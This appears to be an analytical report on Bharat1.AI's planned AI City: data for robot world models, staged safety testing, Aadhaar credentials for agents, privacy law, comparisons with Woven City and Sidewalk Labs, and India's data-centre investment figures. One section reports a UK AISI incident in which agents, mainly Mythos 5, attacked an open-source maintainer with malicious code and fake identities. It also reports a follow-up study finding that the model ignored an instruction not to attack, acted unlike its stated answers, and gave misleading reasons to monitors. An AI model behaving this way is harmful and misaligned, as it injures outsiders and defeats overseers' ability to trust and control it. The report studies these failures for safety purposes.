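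The developers then remove from the recordings blurred images, broken files and most of the hours when nothing happens, but keep rare events such as near misses.

The next task is to label actions, because a robot has to predict what would change if it behaved differently. A model trained only on recordings of traffic can learn that scooters often slow down at a crossing. To learn whether they slow down because a robot has moved forward, it needs examples in which the robot moved and others in which it waited. Robots can log their own commands automatically, but developers have to estimate people's movements from video or pay someone to describe them.

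These labels take up little space. A robot with 30 joints that records three four-byte numbers per joint 100 times a second produces 0.29 megabits per second, about 3% of one camera's stream.

In one common design, the model turns what the sensors record at time *t* into a list of numbers, *z(t)*. It combines this with the robot's action, *a(t)*, to predict the next list:

*predicted z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t))*

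The function *f* is the model. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted list and the list computed from the next recording. Other designs predict the video images themselves. For a longer forecast, the model uses each prediction as the next starting point, and errors accumulate. If its estimate of the scooter's speed is off by half a metre per second, the predicted position will be off by a metre after two seconds.

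Developers test the finished model on recordings they kept out of training. They should hold back whole streets, since two clips from the same corner can be so alike that a model does well by memorising the training clips. A good forecast doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so the last test is to let a robot plan with the model and count how often the robot succeeds.

### Why varied data is worth more

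Much of an exabyte of data from an office district would be repetitive. A camera that runs all year records for 8,760 hours, but office staff are present for only about 2,000 of those. More than three quarters of the footage would show an empty or nearly empty room, and much of the rest would show people sitting at desks.

Robot experiments support the case for variety. Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). Robots did better in unfamiliar places as the number of training locations and objects grew. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping.

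The American company Physical Intelligence found much the same in homes when it varied the number of homes used to train *π0.5* (2025), a model that controls household robots. With about 100 training homes, the model did about as well in an unfamiliar home as one whose training had included that home. The company had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks, and most of the training examples came from other robots and the web.

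A single 70-acre site would have many desks and corridors but few kitchens, farms or factories, so a robot that learned there might struggle elsewhere. But the district could produce a synchronised record of many people and robots in the same streets over several years, which would be hard to match by collecting data at scattered sites. Researchers could use this record to study how crowds adapt to robots, or how several robots share a pavement.

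### What other teams have achieved with less

An exabyte holds 222 million hours of video at 10 megabits per second. Several teams produced useful results in 2025 and 2026 with a small fraction of that much data.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video, then added less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, including the arms' movements. In two laboratories absent from the training data, a robot arm that used the model for planning picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25% of attempts.

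The robotics company Generalist AI collected far more real data. For *GEN-0* (2025), it gathered 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces, and it was adding 10,000 hours a week. As the company added data, its larger models kept improving on later tasks, while its smaller models stopped benefiting. This is good evidence for Bharat1.AI's view that robots need real-world data, though it comes from a company that sells robot models.

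Simulation is a cheaper source of data. When NVIDIA announced its humanoid robot model GR00T N1 in March 2025, it reported generating 780,000 simulated examples in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to real data improved the model's performance by 40% over real data alone. A simulator records every action exactly, so nobody has to label the data. But it can misrepresent friction, cloth or a person's reaction, and developers need real measurements to find those mistakes.

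An NVIDIA-led team trained the world model *DreamDojo* (2026) on another source, 44,000 hours of first-person video. Such video has no record of the wearer's commands, so the model inferred a substitute for each action from the change between frames. After further training on a small amount of robot data, it could predict the results of a robot's movements at about 10 frames per second. Wearable cameras in the AI City could produce similar video.

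The last column of the table shows how long the AI City would take to record the same number of hours if its whole exabyte were video at 10 megabits per second.

| Effort | Main data | Hours | Time the AI City would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video | 1,000,000 | 39 hours |
| V-JEPA 2, second stage | Robot recordings with actions | 62 | 9 seconds |
| GEN-0 | Real handling of objects | 270,000 | 11 hours |
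| DreamDojo | Video from people's viewpoint | 44,000 | 1.7 hours |
| GR00T N1 | Simulated demonstrations | 6,500 | 15 minutes |

Bharat1.AI could therefore discard 95% of its data and still have 11 million hours a year, about 40 times as much as Generalist AI had in 2025. Standard cloud storage for those 50 petabytes would cost Rs 126 crore ($14 million) a year. Choosing the right 5% and labeling it would be harder and more expensive than storing it.

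### Whether internet data is enough

For robots, the evidence mostly supports the company's view, given in IT Voice, that internet data alone is not enough. All four robot efforts in the table used data beyond ordinary internet video, and Meta's model needed recordings that included actions before it could control a robot arm.

But Meta's model learned how objects generally move from a million hours of internet video, and 62 hours of robot data were then enough to connect that knowledge to a robot. When Physical Intelligence left web data out of training, its robots did worse when someone asked for an unfamiliar kind of object. Leaving out data from other robots hurt performance more broadly. The two sources seem to teach different things, so a developer would want both.

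The argument is much weaker for software agents, which have become far more capable without a city to learn in. As of late 2026, agents based on language models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Soni is still partly right that they are uneven, because they are less reliable when their results can't be checked automatically.

The company is right that agents need more than text from the internet. Developers also train those agents by trial and error on computers, for example by rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests. But so far this additional experience has come mainly from software. The AI City could add records of how people give agents work and correct their mistakes. Those records might be valuable, but they would be a tiny part of the exabyte.

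Bharat1.AI could test its premise in the Superpark, without 70 acres. Soni told TelecomLive that the robots and researchers there would create real-world data, but as of early December 2026 the company does not appear to have released a dataset. It could record a few hundred hours in the Superpark, including actions, and train two versions of the same model, one with the recordings and one without. If the version trained with the recordings controlled a robot better in a building absent from its training data, the company would have its first evidence that a larger district might be worth recording.

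## Judge the plan to test AI agents and robots among people

The people who supplied the AI City's data would also work among AI agents and robots that were still being tested. Bharat1.AI presents this as a safety measure, a "city-scale validation framework" in which developers would check them before wide use. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published its test methods, the results a system would need to pass, or the names of anyone who would oversee the tests or could stop one.

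### What the company has said about testing

The February statement in SMEStreet includes promises of "robust validation layers" and "measurable, verifiable intelligence systems", but no metrics. Soni told Deccan Herald that the first phase would take place in "controlled, real-world conditions". That could mean a fenced hall or an ordinary corridor with cameras.

Starting in one building and moving to a district later is sensible. But the plan doesn't make the second phase depend on results from the first, and the 36-month deadline applies regardless of those results. Soni said in February that the Superpark already had robots, so the missing rules may already matter to its tenants.

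SPARC, the AI safety centre among Bharat1.AI's research partners, could help design the tests. It could not also be the independent reviewer, because a partner has an interest in the project going ahead.

### Taking a delivery robot through the stages

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to send a parcel to another building. The agent picks a route, uses the building's software to open doors and call a lift, and directs a wheeled robot carrying the parcel.

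The developers first write down what could go wrong. The robot could hit someone or block a fire exit. The agent could send the parcel to the wrong person, obey a forged message, or open a door it has no permission to use. For each hazard, the developers choose a measure and a limit before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a near miss didn't count.

The table shows one possible programme. The thresholds are examples, not legal standards.

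| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100,000 virtual trips, with wet floors, running children, lost connections and forged messages | No collision that braking could have prevented; no door opened without permission | Whether real people and floors behave like the simulated ones |
| Closed area | 3,000 trips among dummies and trained staff; the agent controls a copy of the door system | Every emergency stop within 1.5 metres | How untrained people react |
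| Shared space, supervised | One route at quiet hours, with a person beside the robot holding a stop button | No injury; fewer than one near miss per 1,000 trips | Rare failures, crowds, deliberate interference |
| Shared space, wider use | More routes and robots, with remote supervision | Continued results within the same limits | Behaviour in other districts |

The closed area lets developers check the simulator as well as the robot. At 6 km/h, a robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second needs about 1.3 metres to stop. If the real robot needs 2 metres, the simulator understated the risk of collisions, and the developers should correct it and repeat the first stage.

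In the shared space, anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot, and a named safety officer should be able to stop the whole trial without asking its sponsor. The operator should report injuries and near misses on a fixed timetable. An outside reviewer should see the original logs and approve each new stage. These rules matter more than usual at Bharat1.AI because its tenants would own the machines and its income could depend on keeping those tenants.

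### How many clean trips are enough

A robot that has never hurt anyone may simply not have made many trips. If *p* is the chance of a failure on one trip, the chance of *n* trips in a row without a failure is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with the result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, the expression is close to *e* to the power of *−pn*, which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

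The next table assumes that each robot makes 20 trips a day. It shows how long 100 robots would take to collect the evidence, and how many failures would still be consistent with that evidence if the district later ran 1,000 robots.

| Trips without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Time for 100 robots | Failures still possible with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Under 4 hours of a 24-hour day | 200 a day |
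| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 days | 20 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 150 days | 1 every 5 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 4.1 years | 1 every 50 days |

This is the best argument for a large testbed. A district with thousands of robots could record three million trips in a few months, which a small laboratory can't do. But the robots would have to operate among people before anyone had the evidence that they were safe. Developers can reduce this problem by counting near misses, which are more frequent than injuries, and by starting with light, slow robots that can do little damage.

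The formula works only if the trips are independent and resemble the robot's future use. A thousand trips down the same empty corridor are little evidence of how a robot will behave in a crowded canteen. The count also restarts after a major software update, because the clean record applies only to the old version. If developers had only 100 robots and updated the agent every month, they might never complete a trial of 300,000 trips on one version.

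Software agents would produce evidence much faster. If each of the 25,000 agents completed 50 tasks a day, together they would complete three million in under two and a half days. At that rate, even one failure per million tasks would mean more than one failure a day across the district. An agent's failure is also easier to miss than a collision, so a task with no reported problem may still have failed.

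### Why a live test can harm people outside it

A British test in July 2026 shows how an agent can reach people who never agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

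In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier because the institute had no monitoring designed for agents as they worked.

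In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that they had replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. But when asked directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

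Bharat1.AI therefore couldn't establish that an agent is safe by asking it questions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared acted inconsistently with their answers. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5 also gave false reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, which could mislead a monitor that relies on an agent's own reasoning.

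These findings support both sides of the argument about live testing. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, developers will learn more by testing it in ordinary work with real users, as Soni proposes. But a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could harm them during such tests. The incident happened under unusual conditions: the task was hard, some instructions contained mistakes, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It doesn't show how often office agents would fail.

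An AI agent with an internet connection could affect systems outside the 70-acre site, even if a fence kept delivery robots inside. Each agent should therefore have access only to the systems its task needs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. After the incident, the institute decided to justify internet access case by case, build monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and seek a review by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

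Agents can also influence one another. One agent in the British test left public messages that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent. With 25,000 agents in the same district, one bad instruction could cause many failures at once, and the 3/*n* calculation would be far too optimistic.

### Testing universal basic intelligence

Universal basic intelligence, the plan to give everyone capable agents, is easier to test than robot safety. According to clickerchoice, each of the AI City's 25,000 researchers and builders would have an "agentic digital twin" linked to their digital identity, and would also work with robots. Access would not be universal even on the campus unless the cleaners, guards and canteen staff also had agents.

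Soni's suggested gain of 1.5 or 2 times is large enough to measure in a small experiment. Bharat1.AI could give agents to a random half of a group doing comparable work and count the finished tasks that pass an independent check. It should include the time people spend correcting the agents. A common formula for the number of people needed in each half is:

*16 × (spread of individual output ÷ gain to detect)²*

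If individual output typically varies by 50% of the average, detecting a 50% gain takes only 16 people in each half, while detecting a 5% gain takes 1,600 in each half. The Superpark probably had several hundred occupants by April, so the company could already have tested Soni's claim there, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

### Whose agent is this?

Another problem is that strangers may not know who is responsible for an agent's actions. If an agent orders equipment for a researcher, the supplier needs to know who will pay and whether that person approved the purchase. Soni wants to go further, and in his keynote, reported by Entrepreneur India, he imagined an agent that takes a job at a company and earns money for its owner. The employer would need to know whom to pay and whom to hold responsible for mistakes.

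Aadhaar could answer part of this. An agent can't have an Aadhaar number, which belongs to a person, but its owner could use one to register it. Bharat1.AI has not described a design. A plausible one would have three steps:

1. The owner proves their identity with a fingerprint, a face scan or a one-time code. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, compares it with its records and answers yes or no.
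2. A trusted organisation issues a digital credential for the agent. It contains the agent's public cryptographic key and the limits of its authority, such as purchases up to Rs 5,000 until Friday.
3. The agent signs each request with a matching secret key. The supplier checks the signature and the limits, and confirms that the owner has not cancelled the credential.

Only the first step uses Aadhaar, and the supplier never has to see the number. *Semantic Electronic Trust Utility* (2026), an Indian white paper, proposes similar public infrastructure. A consortium would connect Aadhaar with India's payment, document and data-sharing systems and let people reuse privacy-preserving proofs. The proposal includes AI agents from the start, so Bharat1.AI might be able to use a shared system rather than build its own.

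A credential identifies an agent's owner but doesn't prevent the agent from doing harm. Mythos 5 could have held a valid credential and still attacked the software project. Credentials would have made it harder for Mythos 5 to create fake identities, but only on websites that required one from every user.

### What the law allows private firms to do with Aadhaar

A private company can't simply connect its agents to the Aadhaar database. In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down the provision that had let companies demand Aadhaar authentication under a contract. Parliament amended the law in 2019 to allow voluntary use in certain cases, mainly by banks and telecom companies. Under rules from January 2025, a private organisation can also propose a use for purposes such as innovation or easier access to services. It has to apply through a central or state government department, which must support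 the proposal, and UIDAI must be satisfied with its security.

Bharat1.AI could try this route, but it has not announced an application. A simpler option is offline verification, in which a person shares a digitally signed Aadhaar document and the company checks the signature without contacting the central database. That would be enough to register an agent's owner. Using Aadhaar has to be voluntary in either case, so the company couldn't make it a condition of entering the campus.

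Critics of Aadhaar worry about surveillance. If an agent contacted the central system for each of 50 daily tasks, it would leave more than 18,000 records a year, enough to reconstruct much of its owner's working life. The three-step design answers most of this objection, because the owner contacts UIDAI once and the agent then uses its own key. The agent could use a different key with each supplier so that suppliers couldn't combine their records. The organisation that issues the credentials would still know who owned every agent, so the company would have to limit what that organisation keeps and who can see it.

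The other main objection is exclusion. Worn fingerprints, poor connections and outdated phone numbers can make authentication fail. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that about 12% of authentication attempts for government services were failing. Some people will have succeeded on another attempt, but at a similar rate, about 3,000 of 25,000 people would fail on their first try. Foreign researchers on short visits would usually have no Aadhaar number.

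Supporters can reply that the law requires an alternative for people who can't or won't use Aadhaar. A passport or an employer's credential would work. But these alternatives weaken the case for using Aadhaar on the campus, where a staff badge could already link each agent to its owner. Aadhaar would be more useful when agents dealt with banks, shops and employers elsewhere.

### Consent from people on campus

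Cameras and robots would record everyone in the district, including visitors, cleaners and delivery drivers. India's main privacy law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The government published the rules for it in mid-November 2025, with duties starting in phases:

| Start | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, which enforces the law |
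| Mid-November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent |
| Mid-May 2027 | The main duties on companies: notice, consent, security, breach reports and deletion |

On this timetable, the main duties begin more than a year after the Superpark opened but 21 months before the AI City testbed is due. Until those duties begin, rules from 2011 require companies to get written consent for sensitive data such as biometrics, but they offer much less protection against ordinary video.

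Under the 2023 law, consent must be free, specific and informed, and a person must give it through a clear action. A sign saying that cameras are in use would probably not be enough. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The law lets employers process some data without consent for employment purposes, but training a world model for other companies would be hard to describe as an employment purpose.

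Even a few refusals would affect many recordings. If 5% of people refused and a typical street scene contained 20 people, 64% of scenes would include at least one person who had refused. If 1% refused, 18% of scenes would. The company would have to blur those people or discard the scenes. Colleagues might still recognize someone with a blurred face by their clothes, walk or daily route, and blurring could remove the glance that shows whether a pedestrian has seen the robot.

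The law may not require consent for all of this work. It exempts processing that is necessary for research if the company follows set standards and doesn't use the data to make decisions about a particular person. Training a general model of how crowds move might qualify, but using a robot to recognise a worker and decide whether to let them through a door would not. Because the exemption could cover much of the project, the company's own rules on recording may matter as much as the statute. The company has not announced any such rules.

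Even where the law requires consent, people might not give it freely. A junior employee whose company moves into the AI City can realistically refuse to be recorded only if they can still do their job. Camera-free routes and workspaces would make it possible to refuse and keep working.

### Toyota's Woven City

Woven City, near Mount Fuji in Japan, is the closest working comparison. Toyota announced it in 2020 and launched it in September 2025 on the site of a former factory. Toyota (2026) reported 100 residents in 50 households by April 2026 and expected about 300 over time. Woven by Toyota (2025), the subsidiary that runs the project, had planned in January 2025 for about 360 in the first phase. Toyota plans an eventual population of about 2,000.

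Woven City may gain more residents. According to its website, applications from people living in the surrounding Shizuoka Prefecture closed on 19 August 2026. But even its full population would be less than a tenth of the AI City's 25,000, and Toyota, a large and experienced manufacturer, took more than five years to go from announcing the city to having its first 100 residents.

Woven City's testing arrangements are much clearer than Bharat1.AI's. Developers build prototypes in a workshop, try them in a separate test field and then take them to the residential area, according to Woven by Toyota (2026). The workshop opened last, in April 2026, so the full sequence was not available during the residential area's first seven months of use.

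The first residents were mainly employees of Toyota and its subsidiary, with their families. They chose to move to a place that openly exists for testing, so their consent is easier to establish than a passer-by's. But employees may find it hard to criticise their employer's products, and may not react as the public would. Woven by Toyota has introduced a data system intended to respect individual preferences, along with AI that analyses camera footage and predicts people's behaviour. In its announcement, the company doesn't explain what happens to footage of someone who refuses.

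By April, Toyota's project had 24 participating companies and groups and about 100 residents. That many residents can give useful early feedback on a product, but they are too few for finding rare dangers. If each resident received one robot delivery a day, a full year without a failure would only show that the failure rate was below about 1 in 12,000. Toyota's accounts from April and June describe current projects, including robot deliveries and a traffic safety system, but give no figures for accidents prevented.

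### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, spent two and a half years planning a sensor-filled district on Toronto's waterfront. The site, Quayside, covered 12 acres, about a sixth of the AI City's planned area. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, before building the district.

Consent was a problem from early on. According to the Centre for Free Expression (2019), Sidewalk Labs argued that individual consent is hard to obtain in public spaces. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner who advised the company, agreed and concluded that it should strip identifying details from all data collected there. She resigned in 2018 after learning that the company would not make this mandatory, according to York University's *Sidewalk Labs Withdraws from Quayside Development Project* (2020). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) went to court over the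 project in 2019.

Another dispute was about who would make the rules. In *Affidavit of Ellen Goodman Sworn April 20 2020*, an expert statement for the CCLA's case, Goodman (2020) objected that Sidewalk Labs was often both making the rules and subject to them. It would make the first decision about what data to collect and whether people could opt out. In October 2019 the company accepted that Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site, and its government partners would control data governance. Bharat1.AI has no equivalent public partner, so at present it would govern its own data collection, a role that Sidewalk Labs had to give up.

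Waterfront Toronto also had an expert panel that could question the plans in public. In *DSAP Preliminary Commentary and Questions* (2019), members called Sidewalk Labs' proposal of more than 1,500 pages "frustratingly abstract" and doubted that some ideas would work at Quayside's scale. They wanted the first services to meet performance targets before the company could extend them to a second site. In the *DSAP Supplemental Report on the Sidewalk Labs Digital Innovation Appendix (DIA)* (2020), the panel found the later documents much better but still asked how anyone would measure success, what they would compare the results with, and what would happen if a technology failed. Bharat1.AI has published far less than Sidewalk Labs had when the panel first complained.

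Chief executive Dan Doctoroff blamed the withdrawal on economic uncertainty, saying the company could no longer make the 12 acres financially viable without giving up core parts of the plan (Wray, 2020, *Sidewalk Labs drops Toronto smart city plans*). The CCLA (2020) credited residents' opposition and its own lawsuit. Both could have contributed, because the pandemic had just unsettled the property market and Waterfront Toronto's board was due to vote on the project less than two weeks after the withdrawal.

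Sidewalk Labs never tested its services on residents of Quayside, so the project produced no evidence on whether a purpose-built district makes new technology safer. The company ran only a small trial in its exhibition space, where three cameras measured people's movements. Even there, the expert panel faulted the company for storing the data outside Canada in case of a local failure, since briefly losing the data would have done little harm.

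## Measure the project against India's $200 billion data centre target

Bharat1.AI announced its project on 17 February 2026. At the same summit that day, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, forecast more than $200 billion of investment. The AI City's reported budget of $650 million is about 0.3% of that. Its contribution to India's data centres would be even smaller, because most of the money would go on land and offices.

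### What the $200 billion covers

The $200 billion figure is a forecast that ministers have repeated, and what it covers has changed. On 1 February, the day of the national budget, Vaishnaw said a proposed tax break for foreign cloud companies would bring in "up to $200 billion" and create demand for related industries, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2026–27* (2026).

At the summit, Vaishnaw used the figure more broadly. The official account, Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026), puts investment in India's whole "AI ecosystem" at more than $200 billion over two years. In his own words, printed in *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, Vaishnaw said the "investment opportunity" across all five layers of AI technology would probably exceed that sum. Those layers run from energy to applications, so the total could include venture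 capital for a small software startup.

Press reports narrowed the claim again. ThePrint's *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres* (2026) kept the two-year period but applied the whole sum to data centres. The Associated Press report *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026), which drew on an email interview with Vaishnaw, also mentions only data centres but gives a looser period of "the next few years".

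Late in the summit, on 20 February, Vaishnaw said that commitments had passed $250 billion, according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*. Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026) lists commitments for data centres, computing, connectivity and power. This total can't be compared directly with the two-year forecast because it adds up company pledges that span much longer periods.

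The two largest pledges came from Indian conglomerates, with Reliance Industries promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani Group $100 billion by 2035, according to The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026). Roy adds three American companies whose plans date from late 2025: Google with $15 billion over five years, Microsoft with $17.5 billion over four, and Amazon with $35 billion by 2030. The five pledges total $277.5 billion, so they alone could account for the whole $250 billion.

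If each company spent its pledge evenly over time, the five would spend about $80 billion in two years, or 40% of the $200 billion forecast, and about $250 billion in seven and a half years. The forecast therefore looks unrealistic over two years but fits the pledges well over a longer period.

Ministers have since moved towards the longer period. IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India’s data centre industry* (2026) reported that the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, repeated the $200 billion figure for data centres on 2 September. On 26 October he gave a period of seven to eight years for it, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026). That is about $27 billion a year instead of $100 billion.

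Even $27 billion a year would be a huge increase. Investors put only $13–15 billion in total into Indian data centres from 2020 to 2024, according to a Rubix Data Sciences report described in ChinaTechNews.com's *Here’s how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026).

It is also unclear how much of the $200 billion is new. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) states that nearly $70 billion of data centre investment was under way before the summit and another $90 billion had been announced. EconoTimes says the government has not explained whether the $200 billion includes these sums. If it does, ministers are forecasting only about $40 billion beyond what companies had started or announced by mid-February.

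### The tax break for foreign cloud companies

The main incentive is a tax holiday until 2047 that the government proposed in its 2026–27 budget. Without it, a foreign company that rents out computing from servers in India might owe Indian tax on some of its worldwide income if tax officials decided that the servers gave it a taxable presence there. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so an unexpected tax bill in its tenth year could make the investment unprofitable.

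According to the Press Information Bureau, a foreign company's income from customers abroad is free of Indian tax for 21 years if the government approves both the company and the data centre and an Indian company operates the building. The foreign company must also serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable.

The Indian operator also pays tax. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign company, a "safe harbour" of 15% applies, a profit margin that tax officials generally accept without a detailed audit, as Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) explains. For example, if an American cloud company's Indian subsidiary spent Rs 1,000 crore a year on running a data centre, it would declare a profit of Rs 150 crore and, at a tax rate of about 25%, pay roughly Rs 38 crore. The parent would owe India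 no tax on Rs 2,000 crore earned from German customers who used the same servers.

Supporters argue that India gains more than the tax on the subsidiary. Vaishnaw told reporters that makers of AI servers wanted to set up plants in India and that chip production could follow. The objection is that India is giving a long tax exemption for data centres that use a lot of land, water and power. When reporters raised this on budget day, Vaishnaw mentioned one startup that had cut energy use by 35% and another working on a nuclear generator small enough to fit in a server rack. The first could reduce the problem, but the second is too uncertain to rely on for power.

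Bharat1.AI would gain little directly from the tax break. It is an Indian company, so its profits would be taxable even if it ran an approved data centre for a foreign customer. It could benefit indirectly if more GPUs in India led to lower prices for its tenants.

### The largest pledges and what companies had built

The table compares the main pledges. Rupee amounts are converted at 90 to the dollar.

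| Company | Pledge | Purpose | Timetable | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion | Several gigawatts of AI data centres | Seven years | 120 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| Adani | $100 billion | Data centres running on renewable power | By 2035 | CoreWeave plans to use 240 MW at one site |
| Amazon | $35 billion | Its whole Indian business, including AI | By 2030 | Unclear |
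| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI infrastructure | Four years | Unclear |
| Google | $15 billion | AI hub of about 1 GW in Visakhapatnam | Five years | Land registered, site work under way |
| Tata | Up to $7.8 billion | Campus of up to 1 GW in Hyderabad | In phases | Land secured |

Google's project in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh, has the clearest record of progress. The company announced it in October 2025. *Google In Vizag* (Satya, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Google had broken ground. By September, 425 acres for the data centres had been registered to two companies, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy. In October, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), described excavators clearing forest and farmland.

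Google had registered land 11 months after its announcement. Almost ten months after its own announcement, Bharat1.AI has not named a site for a district one sixth as large. Google has far more money and the state government's backing, so the gap is weak evidence of how competent Bharat1.AI's founders are. But Google's registration shows that a serious land purchase can leave public evidence within a year.

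Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has said Google's data centre will open on 15 August 2028, according to Aruna (2026) in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*. The date probably applies to only part of the project, because Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* that only the first phase would open in 2028 and that the hub would eventually have three campuses.

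Local opposition could still slow it down. Activists want a moratorium on new data centres in Andhra Pradesh until there is more evidence of their effects, according to *Power, water, jobs* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Google's Alexander Smith told AFP that the company chose air cooling because its own study had found pressure on local water supplies. He also promised that Google would pay for the necessary power infrastructure. But the company does not disclose how much power each site can use, so residents cannot easily check the effect on the grid.

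Reliance's first deadline is much closer. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, promised in February that 120 MW would start running in 2026 (Kariappa, 2026, *AI Impact Summit*). In June, Yadav (2026), in *Reliance AGM 2026*, reported that the company was keeping to that date. By early December, no one appears to have published confirmation that the capacity is running. The 120 MW would add 7.5% to the 1.6 GW that India had in June.

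Reliance also agreed in June to build a 168 MW data centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat, within two years and lease capacity to Meta, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). A tenant as large as Meta makes a project much easier to finance, and Bharat1.AI has not announced any tenants for the AI City.

At the summit, Tata announced an agreement with OpenAI for 100 MW of data centre capacity, which could later grow to 1 GW. In September its subsidiary HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). The announcement does not name OpenAI as a customer for the campus. HyperVault will build in phases as demand and technology require, so the 1 GW capacity and Rs 70,000 crore ($7.8 billion) investment are upper limits.

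The pledges can't be added together because they may overlap. CoreWeave's 240 MW cloud, for example, will be on an Adani campus, so Adani could count the building and CoreWeave the chips, or both could count the same equipment. Estimates for Amazon, Microsoft and Google also differ. The Rubix report puts their combined total at $67.5 billion, while an ICICI Securities report puts it at $80.5 billion, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026).

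Totals this large are common at Indian investment summits. Naidu said in November that Andhra Pradesh alone had attracted proposals worth Rs 32.49 lakh crore (about $361 billion) since June 2024, according to Aruna. That figure covers all industries and is far more than the national AI forecast. Some of the proposals are only memoranda of understanding.

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in October and November 2026, but none of the companies in the table appears to have publicly cancelled or postponed an Indian project because of it. Google added to its plans on 1 December, when it and the Andhra Pradesh government announced local assembly of AI hardware and a logistics programme, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). The fall could matter more for a company like Bharat1.AI, which still has to find outside investors, than for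 Google, which can pay for construction from its profits.

Power may limit construction more than money does. ICICI Securities warned of delays in connecting data centres to the grid and expected their water use to more than double by 2030. It also counted more than 10.5 GW of projects for which developers had land but little else. According to the Rubix report, India added only 387 MW in 2025, though that was twice the previous year's total. IANS's *India’s data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) gives an industry forecast of 6 GW, which would require India to add more than three times its 2025 total every year.

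### How many megawatts $650 million would buy

Google's pledge is about 23 times the AI City's reported budget, and Reliance's is 169 times that budget. Comparing megawatts is more useful, because they measure how much computing equipment a data centre can power.

A data centre's cost per megawatt depends heavily on whether it includes the chips. A 400 MW Adani project would reportedly cost Rs 28,000–30,000 crore without GPUs, or Rs 70–75 crore per megawatt. HyperVault's upper limits also work out at Rs 70 crore per megawatt, which suggests that its price leaves out most of the chips, though the announcement doesn't specify. The table converts the AI City's whole budget, about Rs 5,850 crore, into megawatts at these rates and three higher ones.

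| Basis for the cost | Cost per MW | Capacity for $650 million |
|---|---|---|
| HyperVault's campus in Hyderabad | $7.8 million | 84 MW |
| Adani's 400 MW, without GPUs | $7.8–8.3 million | 78–84 MW |
| Google's hub, if $15 billion pays for 1 GW | $15 million | 43 MW |
| India's growth from 1.6 to 6 GW for $110 billion | $25 million | 26 MW |
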